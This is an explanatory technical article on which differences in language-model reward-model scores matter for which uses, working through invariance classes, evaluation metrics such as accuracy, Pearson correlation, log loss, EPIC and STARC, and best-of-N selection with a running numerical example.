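# Comparing language-model reward models: which differences in their scores matter for which use

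## What does it mean to compare reward models while ignoring some difference in their scores?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several sampled responses, to train a language model towards responses that people prefer, and to block responses that score too low. They often have to choose between several reward models for the same job.

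Whether a difference between two reward models' scores matters depends on how the scores are used, so anyone comparing reward models must first decide which differences to ignore. For example, one model may score every response ten points higher than another and still lead to the same choices. Two models that rank all responses in the same order may still give different results when a developer trains on their scores.

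### How a reward model gets its scores

A language model, called the policy, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The reference policy is the fixed model from which sampling or training starts. The reward model is a separate function that assigns a score r(x, y) to each response.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote, collect human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's scores while holding it close to the fine-tuned model. They often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its final output layer with a head that returns a single number. One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language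 models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, with a reminder to check a recent source. The only training signal from this comparison is that the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the reason for working with comparisons: a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two responses is better. But it takes an assumption to get from choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

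P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training is logistic regression on score differences. It minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the one they rejected.

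Now add a constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to one prompt, possibly a different constant for each prompt. The difference that enters the formula becomes

(r(x, y1) + c(x)) − (r(x, y2) + c(x))
= r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The constant c(x) cancels, so every predicted preference and the training loss stay the same. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot reveal c(x), however many there are. Zhao concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is thus no reason to think the policy answered the first prompt better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a well-known under-specification issue and mention that it is commonly settled by shifting the scores so that their mean is zero on every prompt.

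Scale is different, at least in theory, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities. With enough repeated labels on the same pairs, the observed frequencies would determine the size of every score gap. Real datasets have too few repeated labels for this. If a reward model already ranks every training pair as the annotators did, multiplying all its scores by three lowers the loss further, because −log σ(t) keeps falling as the gap t grows. How large the scores end up depends partly on when training stops and how heavily the developers penalise large values, so two teams with the same data can easily arrive at different scales.

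The spacing of the scores also depends partly on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Bradley-Terry is one of a family of random utility models, in which each response has a latent reward and people's choices reflect that reward plus noise. Gumbel noise gives the logistic function, while other noise distributions give other functions and other losses. The per-prompt constant cancels in any model where only the difference between rewards matters, but the reward gap inferred from "70% of people preferred this response" changes with the noise distribution.

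Comparisons can also leave open the offset between the scores of two groups of responses to the same prompt. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes raters who compare chain-of-thought responses (those that write out their reasoning) only with each other, and direct answers only with other direct answers. The reward model learns the order within each group, but the comparisons only weakly determine the offset between the groups. An error in that offset shifts one group's scores relative to the other's, so it can reverse the order of a chain-of-thought response and a direct one. None of the classes of change below covers this kind of error.

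### Four classes of change

Most of what follows requires only four classes of change to the scores. In the table, a and a(x) are positive numbers, c(x) is any number, and g is a strictly increasing function that may differ from prompt to prompt.

| Class of change | New score | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt offset | r + c(x) | Every score difference within a prompt |
| Offset plus common scale | a · r + c(x) | Ratios of such differences, within and between prompts |
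| Offset plus per-prompt scale | a(x) · r + c(x) | Ratios of differences within one prompt |
| Any order-preserving transformation per prompt | g(r) | The order of the responses to each prompt, ties included |

The classes are nested. A per-prompt offset is an offset plus common scale with a = 1. A common scale is a per-prompt scale that is the same for every prompt. Adding an offset and multiplying by a positive factor preserves order, as do many other transformations.

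In a wider class, more reward models count as the same, so fewer statements hold for all of them. "y3 leads y2 by two points" stays true if we add a constant to every score on a prompt, but not if we also rescale the scores. "The lead of y3 over y2 is twice as large on this prompt as on that one" stays true if we also multiply all scores by the same positive factor, but not if the factor varies by prompt. "y3 leads y2 by exactly as much as y2 leads y1" stays true even then. If we allow any order-preserving transformation, we can say only that y3 is above y2 and y2 is above y1.

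These distinctions can disappear in small samples. When a prompt has only two responses, shifting and stretching can turn any pair of unequal scores into any other pair in the same order, so per-prompt scaling is equivalent to order-preserving change. Differences in relative spacing appear only with three or more responses. Likewise, a single prompt isn't enough to distinguish a scale shared by all prompts from one that varies by prompt.

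Published work has used both the narrowest and the widest classes in the table. Rafailov and colleagues use the narrowest, defining two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), by Sun, Shen and Ton, uses the widest. It argues that learning a reward model up to a monotonic transformation is sufficient for optimising responses, because the transformation may change the preference probabilities but not the result of optimisation. The paper calls this target order consistency and names sampling-based optimisation as a setting where it suffices. The argument works for optimisation procedures that find the highest-scoring response, but it does not carry over to those that weigh the size of one score gap against another.

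### A running example

One prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives y1 with probability 0.5, y2 with probability 0.3 and y3 with probability 0.2. Their true quality is in the reverse order, with y3 best and y1 worst. Four reward models score the responses as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
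| y2 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 6 |
| y3 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

All four put the responses in the true order, so an evaluation that looks only at order gives each of them full marks.

On this prompt, B's scores are three times A's. The rest of the example assumes the same factor for every prompt, so A and B differ by a common scale. If the factor varied between prompts, they would differ by a per-prompt scale.

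Each of D's scores is five higher than A's on this prompt, but the two models' scores are identical on a second prompt with the same three responses. The difference between D and A is therefore a per-prompt offset rather than a single shift of the whole scale.

C matches A only under the widest class, because the order of the responses is the only property in the table of classes that they share. A shift and a stretch that keep A's 0 at 0 and its 2 at 2 must also keep y2's score at 1, but C gives y2 0.1. C therefore puts y2 almost level with the worst response, while A puts it halfway between the worst and the best.

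### False differences and false ties

Two reward models are equivalent for a given use of their scores if they lead to the same result. A metric for comparing reward models can make a false difference, by separating two models that are equivalent for the use, or a false tie, by rating two models as equal when they lead to different results. If per-prompt offsets don't affect the use, a metric that separates D from A makes a false difference. If spacing affects the use, a metric that depends only on order makes a false tie between C and A.

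Making a metric ignore more changes can remove false differences, but it can also create false ties, and no setting is right for every purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Someone who only wants to imitate the agent can accept a wrong account of its preferences as long as the imitation works, but someone who wants to understand the agent cannot. False ties seem more dangerous in practice because nothing prompts anyone to investigate them, as a false difference would.

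The closest published work to this test is on reinforcement learning in general, where an agent takes many steps and collects reward along the way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, asked how to measure the distance between two reward functions so that it reflects what happens when someone optimises one in place of the other. They first warn that the obvious measure, the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), can be very large when two functions rank all policies the same way and very small when they rank policies in opposite orders. The first happens when one function is the other multiplied by a large constant, and the second when a function and its negative are both shrunk towards zero.

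STARC distances standardise each reward function by removing the changes that cannot affect the ranking of policies by expected reward, then dividing by a norm to remove scale. The distance is taken between the standardised functions. The STARC paper judges a distance between two reward functions, R1 and R2, by worst-case regret, which is the most reward, according to R1, that one can lose by moving from one policy to another that R2 scores at least as high. A distance is sound if, up to a constant and R1's overall range, it sets an upper limit on that loss, and complete if it also sets a lower limit on the worst case. Soundness rules out false ties, because a distance of zero guarantees no loss, and completeness rules out false differences, because a large distance guarantees that some loss is possible. STARC distances have both properties, and they are zero exactly when two reward functions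 rank all policies alike.

In the general multi-step setting, the main change to remove is potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts that of the state it leaves. For a language model that gives one response and stops, the final state has potential zero, so shaping only adds a constant to all the scores for a given prompt. If the reward model is used to rank policies by their average score, the comparison should therefore ignore a separate offset for each prompt and a single scale shared by all prompts. It should not ignore a different scale for each prompt, because that changes how much a gain on one prompt counts against a loss on another.

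Removing the right changes also made the distance correlate better with regret in their experiments, though these used only small artificial environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Over 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that removes only some of the irrelevant changes. The norms used to measure the remaining difference also mattered, and a different choice lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

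### What the data leave open and what a use can tolerate

Whether a tie or a difference is false depends on the metric and the use. The training data matter too, because they may not determine something that the use depends on. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) puts data and use into one framework.

They treat a data source as a function f, where f(R) is what one would observe, given unlimited data, if R were the true reward function. If the truth is R\*, a sensible learning algorithm may settle on any R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), because the data cannot distinguish them. An application is another function, g, and g(R) is whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. Learning R′ in place of R\* does no harm as long as g(R′) = g(R\*). The data are therefore guaranteed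 to suffice for the application when, for all pairs of reward functions,

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

Each function groups together the reward functions for which it gives the same output. Skalse and colleagues call this grouping the function's invariance partition. The condition requires every group of f to lie inside a single group of g, which they write as f ≤ g and read as "f is no more ambiguous than g". Anything computed from an intermediate object therefore inherits that object's ambiguities. For example, once a pipeline has reduced scores to a ranking, no later step can recover the size of the gaps between scores from the ranking alone.

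For a reward model, let f return the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities for all pairs of responses to each prompt. Each group of f contains reward functions that differ only by a per-prompt offset, which preference data cannot determine. This is a problem only for uses that depend on the offset, such as reading a single score as an absolute quantity. If annotators always chose the better response, their labels would reveal only the order of the responses. The groups of f would then grow to the widest class in the table, and every use that depends on the spacing between scores would lose its guarantee.

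Annotators who never make mistakes therefore reveal less about the reward than annotators who sometimes do, because under Bradley-Terry the rate of mistakes depends on the gap between the two scores. If people choose the worse response 45% of the time, the scores must be close. Skalse and colleagues prove a result of this kind for comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They also show that when outcomes involve chance, noiseless comparisons can be insufficient even for finding an optimal policy. The agent then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one, and it can't do that from the order of the outcomes alone.

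A metric is a third function in this scheme, m, which groups together the reward models it ties. The metric makes no false ties for the use g when m ≤ g, and no false differences when g ≤ m. If both hold, m and g sort reward models into the same groups.

Skalse and colleagues point out that these results describe an ideal case, with unlimited data and people whose choices follow the assumed model exactly. They add that the information about gaps between scores depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. The cancellation of the per-prompt offset is more robust, since it requires only that preferences depend on score differences. The scale and spacing of a real reward model's scores are much less reliable than the theory implies, and any use that relies on them depends partly on how the developers trained the model.

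## Which changes to the scores does each evaluation metric ignore?

A metric ignores a change to the scores if its value stays the same after the change, whatever the labels are. For most metrics, a short proof is enough to check this, by putting the changed scores into the formula and seeing whether the change cancels. The same formula can ignore different changes depending on whether it is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged, or calculated once over all prompts.

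Some metrics compare the scores with people's choices. Others compare them with a gold reward r\*, a second set of scores treated as correct. Human rewards can't be observed directly, so *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used another reward model as the gold reward. In the running example, A's scores serve as the gold reward, so r\* is 0 for y1, 1 for y2 and 2 for y3.

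### Accuracy and rank correlation

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the pairwise accuracy of a reward model on a prompt x as the probability, over pairs of responses y and y′, that

sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r\*(x, y) − r\*(x, y′)),

where the sign is 1, 0 or −1. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the average over the prompts. If g is strictly increasing, g(r(x, y)) − g(r(x, y′)) has the same sign as r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so accuracy ignores any order-preserving transformation. The function g can differ between prompts because accuracy never compares scores across prompts. A, B, C and D all rank the three pairs correctly, and all have an accuracy of 1.

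The function must be strictly increasing. Rounding C's scores to whole numbers gives 0, 0 and 2, which ties y1 and y2. Under Razin and colleagues' definition the tie is an error, so accuracy falls to 2/3. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) penalizes ties less. Its pairwise error is the expected penalty on two responses drawn independently from the reference policy, where the penalty is 1 if the reward model reverses their order and 1/2 if it ties two responses that the gold reward separates. In the running example, the two draws are y1 and y2, in either order, with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the rounded version of C has an error of 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15.

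Kendall's rank correlation contains the same information as accuracy over all pairs. For n responses to one prompt, *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, gives the formula

τ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ sgn(r_i − r_j) · sgn(r\*_i − r\*_j),

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. Each pair in the right order adds 1 and each pair in the wrong order subtracts 1. Without ties, τ is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1. Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with their ranks and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties this is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks. Both correlations use only signs or ranks, so both ignore the same transformations as accuracy. Spearman penalises a response more heavily the further it is from its proper rank.

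Accuracy can also tie reward models that rank responses differently. One model may swap y2 and y3 while another swaps y1 and y2, and each gets two pairs out of three right. Only the second still puts the best response first. Wen and colleagues include a metric for the top of the list, which they call Bo5. It takes five responses, finds the one with the highest score, and reports how far its gold reward exceeds the average, as a share of the largest possible gain:

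(r\*(top-scored response) − mean r\*) / (max r\* − mean r\*).

Bo5 ignores any change to the reward model's scores that leaves the same response on top. This includes every order-preserving transformation, as well as changes that reorder only the lower-ranked responses. Bo5 ignores far fewer changes to the gold reward r\*. Adding a constant to r\* or multiplying it by a positive constant has no effect, but changing the spacing of the gold rewards can alter Bo5's value.

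A metric's name does not always show what it ignores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark from 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 language models. Besides measuring accuracy, it uses each reward model to produce a table of win rates between the language models, and computes the Pearson correlation of that table, row by row, with the human one. Pearson correlation normally depends on the spacing between scores. But if a win only means that one answer scored higher than the other, the win rates depend only on the order of the scores, so the correlation ignores any order-preserving transformation of them. The benchmark's Spearman and Kendall correlations compare rankings of the 20 language models, rather than rankings of several responses to one prompt.

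### Pearson correlation within a prompt

Wen and colleagues also compute a Pearson correlation for each prompt, over five responses, and average the results. The correlation on one prompt is

ρ(x) = cov(r, r\*) / (sd(r) · sd(r\*)),

with the covariance and standard deviations taken over the responses to x. Replace r with a(x) · r + c(x). The constant c(x) disappears when we subtract the mean, and the positive factor a(x) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Within-prompt Pearson correlation therefore ignores a per-prompt offset and a per-prompt scale. It reaches 1 only if one set of scores is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so it does detect a change in spacing. A, B and D have a correlation of 1 with the gold reward, and C has 0.89.

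The spacing between scores matters when a choice involves probabilities. Compare a policy that always gives y2 with one that gives y1 half the time and y3 half the time. Under A, both policies average 1. Under C, the first averages 0.1 and the second averages 1, so the second policy scores higher under C even though C ranks the three responses exactly as A does. Skalse and colleagues use the standard result about utility that two functions agree on all such comparisons exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant. A correlation of 1 on a single prompt therefore means that the reward model and the gold reward rank all policies the same way by average score.

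With only two responses per prompt, the correlation is always 1 or −1 and carries the same information as accuracy. The correlation also depends on how we weight the responses. For example, C's correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.86 if we use the reference probabilities instead of equal weights. If a reward model gives all the responses the same score, the correlation is undefined because the standard deviation of the scores is zero.

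### Log loss and Brier score on predicted preferences

Metrics based on predicted preferences also depend on the size of the score gaps. Let Δ be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the one they rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(Δ), and the two losses on that pair are

log loss = −log σ(Δ)
Brier score = (1 − σ(Δ))².

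A per-prompt offset cancels in Δ, so neither loss changes. The losses don't ignore any other class of change in the table, because σ is strictly increasing and any change to a gap therefore changes the predicted probability. Two reward models with different gaps can have the same average loss on a dataset, but only by coincidence.

Both losses differ between A and B. The predicted preference for y3 over y2 is σ(1) = 0.73 under A and σ(3) = 0.95 under B. Which model does better depends on how consistent the annotators are. If they choose y3 73% of the time, the average log loss is 0.58 for A and 0.86 for B. If they always choose y3, it is 0.31 for A and 0.05 for B. The two models have equal log loss when annotators choose y3 about 87% of the time. The Brier score also favours A in the first case and B in the second, but it can never exceed 1 on a pair, while the log loss of a wrong prediction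 grows roughly in line with the score gap. Multiplying all the scores by a large factor can therefore make a reward model's log loss much worse without changing its accuracy.

Expected calibration error measures only how well the score gaps predict the share of pairs the reward model ranks correctly. It groups pairs into bins by the size of the gap, and in each bin compares the share ranked correctly with the share that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the gaps. The error is the average absolute difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Because it uses only score gaps, it ignores a per-prompt offset but detects a change of scale. A low error doesn't mean that the reward model is useful. A model whose gaps are tiny and random predicts about 50% for every pair and gets about 50% right, so its calibration error is close to zero even though its log loss is about 0.69, no better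 than guessing.

A training loss may add other terms to the log loss. Wen and colleagues, for instance, add a regularisation term in the squared scores, r(x, y)². Adding a constant to the scores changes this term, so the combined loss differs between A and D even though the log loss does not. It therefore helps to check whether reported validation losses include such a term before comparing them.

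### Squared error to a gold reward

The mean squared error is the average of (r(x, y) − r\*(x, y))². It ignores no change to the scores. If r equals r\*, the error is zero, and any change to r on a response that counts in the average makes it positive.

With the three responses weighted equally, the metrics give these results on the first prompt:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
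| Within-prompt Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Predicted preference for y3 over y2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 6.67 | 0.27 | 25 |

A and D differ only by a per-prompt offset, but squared error rates D by far the worst of the four and C almost as good as A. The error of 25 doesn't matter for a use that only chooses between responses to the same prompt, because the offset doesn't change which response scores higher.

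Sriraman and Block object to squared error on similar grounds. Earlier theoretical work on best-of-N assumed that the reward model had a small squared error, but multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes this error without changing which response wins. They show that a reward model can have zero pairwise error and an arbitrarily large squared error. They also doubt that a true numerical reward exists if people only supply comparisons. Even if it does, part of the squared error may come from the arbitrary zero level on each prompt. But they also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward, so an order-only metric is not enough for someone who needs to bound that loss in points.

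Squared error and Pearson correlation are closely related. On one prompt,

mean squared error = (mean r − mean r\*)² + Var(r − r\*).

For D the first term is 25 and the second is zero. The raw error ignores no change to the scores. If we centre each set of scores by subtracting its mean on the prompt, the first term disappears and the error ignores the offset. If we also divide each set by its standard deviation, the error becomes 2(1 − ρ), which depends only on the correlation and so ignores scale as well.

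### Correlation pooled over prompts

A single Pearson correlation over the pooled scores from all prompts still ignores a constant added to every score and a positive factor multiplying every score, but it no longer ignores a separate offset for each prompt.

D's scores are 5, 6 and 7 on the first prompt and 0, 1 and 2 on the second, while A's are 0, 1 and 2 on both. Their correlation is 1 within each prompt, but only 0.31 when we pool the two prompts. Using ranks doesn't solve the problem, since the pooled Spearman correlation is still only 0.48.

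Pooling can also hide a complete disagreement. Suppose one model scores the three responses 0, 1 and 2 on both prompts and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. Their correlation is −1 within each prompt. If we add 100 to both models' scores on the first prompt, the correlation within each prompt stays at −1, but the pooled correlation rises to 0.9995 because almost all the variation is now between prompts. A high pooled correlation may only mean that two reward models give high scores on the same prompts.

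The same problem arises in reinforcement learning over many steps, where the starting state plays the role that the prompt plays here. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) studied a distance based on the correlation between the total rewards of whole episodes. If episodes start from different states, adding potential shaping can drive this distance to either extreme. In one of the paper's tests, with an agent moving along a line, the distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.56.

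One remedy is to normalise the scores on each prompt before pooling. Part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark has 32 sampled responses per prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. For each prompt, they subtract the lowest score and divide by the range, so the scores run from 0 to 1. They then compute the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The normalisation removes each prompt's offset and scale, so A, B and D all become 0, 0.5 and 1, while C becomes 0, 0.05 and 1. If y2 is correct and an incorrect response to another prompt has a normalised score of 0.3, A ranks y2 above that response and C ranks it below. The AUC uses only the order of the pooled scores, but because it compares responses across prompts, that order depends on the spacing of scores within each prompt. The normalisation can also be fragile, since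 one extreme score among the 32 squeezes the others together.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' metric, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares reward functions of the form R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Potential shaping replaces R with R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards at each time step and Φ(s) is the potential of state s. EPIC removes the effect of this shaping in the first of its three steps.

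1. Canonicalise. Choose a distribution over states and one over actions, draw states S and S′ and an action A independently from them, and compute

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term contributes −γΦ(s′) and the third contributes Φ(s), which together cancel this addition. The remaining averages of Φ cancel one another, so shaping does not change the canonical reward.

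2. Standardise. Over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, subtract the mean of each canonical reward and divide by its standard deviation. This removes a constant and a positive scale.

3. Take the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation of the two canonical rewards over the same transitions. It is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. The formula for ρ already includes the second step, so an implementation needs no separate code for it.

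EPIC ignores potential shaping and positive scaling. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from training on one reward function in place of the other, provided that the coverage distribution includes the transitions the trained policies will make. They built a reward function called Mirage to show what can happen when it doesn't. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and 0.00005 on an expert's, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage did badly. The same risk exists for any metric here, because testing on ordinary responses cannot detect errors on responses outside the test set.

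DARD changes the first step by drawing next states from a model of the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it may need the reward of an impossible transition, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has no training data for such transitions and may return almost anything. In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC put a reward model trained on preferences closer to the true reward than one trained by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although policies trained on the preference model earned 32.8 and those trained on the regression model earned 82.3. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the regression model. The paper also reports that DARD becomes sensitive to noise in the reward model when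 neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward.

STARC, which came up earlier for its guarantees about regret, removes one more change. If an action can lead to several next states, we can move reward between those states without altering the action's expected reward. This has no effect on how policies rank, but neither EPIC nor DARD fully removes it. One way of canonicalising in STARC is

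c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment and V(s) is the average future reward from state s under some fixed policy. The choice of canonicalisation, norm and distance matters less in theory than in practice. Skalse and Abate restate the result that any two distances with both of STARC's guarantees stay within constant multiples of each other, so they conclude that no very different metric can do much better.

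Skalse and colleagues also criticise the earlier metrics. EPIC's bound on the loss grows with the overall size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward. DARD can still depend on impossible transitions, and they give an example where it assigns a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies alike. But STARC distances can be inaccurate when estimated from samples. In a test with a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.9 when the true value was 0. The estimates still ranked the other reward functions as expected, so they were more useful for ordering candidates than as absolute distances.

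### The single-turn case

The single-turn version below is a derivation from the definitions of the three metrics and not a result from those papers.

Treat the prompt x as the starting state, the whole response y as the action, and the end of the exchange as a single final state. The reward for the only transition is r(x, y). Potential shaping turns it into

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + γΦ(end) − Φ(x).

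Neither added term depends on y, so together they form the per-prompt offset mentioned earlier, c(x) = γΦ(end) − Φ(x). Since Φ(x) is arbitrary, shaping can produce any per-prompt offset. Treating each token as a separate action gives the same kind of result, because the intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted sum and leave only those of the start and the end. The derivation requires all responses to end in the same state, or at least in states with the same potential. If the final potential differed between responses, shaping could change their order.

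STARC's canonicalisation also becomes simple. There is no reward after the end, so V(end) = 0, and V(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to x. The canonical score is

r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)], with Y drawn from the policy given x.

This is the score minus the mean score for its prompt. There is only one next state, so nothing can be redistributed between next states. EPIC's formula fits less well because it draws actions independently of the state, so it would include the score of an answer about the South African president given in reply to an arithmetic question. DARD's definition has the same defect, because it corrects the next states but not the actions. A sensible single-turn distance therefore draws responses separately for each prompt, centres the scores within each prompt, and takes one Pearson distance over all prompts.

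The single-turn distance ignores a per-prompt offset and a common scale, so the distance between any two of A, B and D is zero. But it changes when scores are rescaled by different amounts on different prompts. If a developer triples A's scores on the first prompt only, the average within-prompt correlation with A is still 1, while the single-turn distance, with equal weights, is 0.23. This is because within-prompt correlation divides by a separate standard deviation on every prompt, whereas the single-turn distance divides once for all prompts and so preserves their relative scales.

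### What each metric ignores and detects

| Metric | Ignores | Detects |
|---|---|---|
| Bo5 | Any change that leaves the same response on top | A different top response, if its gold reward differs |
| Pairwise accuracy; within-prompt Kendall and Spearman | Any order-preserving transformation per prompt | Changes in order, new ties |
| Within-prompt Pearson | Offset plus per-prompt scale | Spacing within a prompt (A from C) |
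| AUC after normalising each prompt to 0–1 | Offset plus per-prompt scale | Spacing, where it changes the order of responses across prompts |
| Single-turn EPIC or STARC distance, on centred scores | Offset plus common scale | Spacing and per-prompt scale |
| Log loss, Brier score and calibration error on predicted preferences | Per-prompt offset | Spacing and any change of scale (A from B) |
| Pearson pooled over prompts | One offset and one positive scale shared by all prompts | Per-prompt offset (A from D), per-prompt scale, spacing |
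| Spearman or Kendall pooled over prompts | One strictly increasing transformation shared by all prompts | Per-prompt changes that alter the order across prompts (A from D) |
| Squared error to a gold reward | Nothing | Every change, including a shift of all scores |

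## Does best-of-N selection use anything beyond the order of the scores?

Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Plain best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. If r(x, y) is the highest of the N scores and g is strictly increasing, then g(r(x, y)) is the highest of the N transformed scores. The function g can differ between prompts, because best-of-N never compares responses to different prompts.

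In the running example with N = 2, best-of-N returns y1 only if both draws are y1, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. It returns y1 or y2 if neither draw is y3, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. It therefore returns y2 with probability 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 and y3 with probability 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The calculation uses the reference probabilities and the order of the responses but none of the scores, so A, B, C and D all give the same result.

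The result also reveals the whole order. Without ties, best-of-2 returns y with probability

π(y)² + 2 · π(y) · (reference probability of all responses ranked below y).

The best-of-2 probabilities and the reference probabilities together determine how much probability lies below each response, which gives the ranking. Two reward models therefore give the same best-of-2 probabilities exactly when they rank the responses alike, provided the reference policy can produce all of them. Any metric that depends on more than order can show a difference that doesn't affect this selection, as squared error does when it gives D an error of 25.

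The formula is simpler when there are very many possible responses and no ties. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher than y. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-N multiplies the reference probability of y by N · F(y)^(N−1). This weight depends only on the rank F(y), which stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Training with a KL penalty also gives more weight to higher-scoring responses, but that weight depends on the score itself.

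### Ties

The argument fails if g is not strictly increasing. For example, rounding C's scores to whole numbers gives y1 and y2 the same score. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, the probabilities of selecting y1, y2 and y3 at N = 2 change from 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36 to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36. The tie matters less as N grows, because the draws are more likely to include y3, which has the highest score.

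A tie for the highest score is worse. Suppose the software caps all scores at 3. A's scores don't change, but B's become 0, 3 and 3. With many draws, selection using A returns y3 almost every time. Selection using B picks at random among the copies of y2 and y3, so it returns y3 only about 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40% of the time. Without the cap, the factor of three between A and B doesn't affect selection because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

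Number formats also round scores. Many systems run neural networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, and 1/32 apart between 4 and 8. In this format 1.00 and 1.01 remain different, but 6.00 and 6.01 both become 6, so even adding 5 to every score can create a tie. Such ties can lower, but never raise, the average rank of the response that best-of-N returns, as measured by the unrounded scores.

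Language models that grade responses on a coarse scale can also produce many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one such judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each, and it gave equal scores in 67% of pairwise comparisons. Choosing by its scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. Ties were only part of the problem, as the judge's scores also correlated weakly with the reference labels within prompts (0.27, against 0.47 overall). In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare the responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

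### Variants that use the size of the gaps

Some variants of best-of-N don't always return the top-scoring response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where T is a temperature (λ in the paper). As T approaches zero, the method becomes plain best-of-N. As T grows, the choice becomes uniform, which is the same as sampling once from the reference policy.

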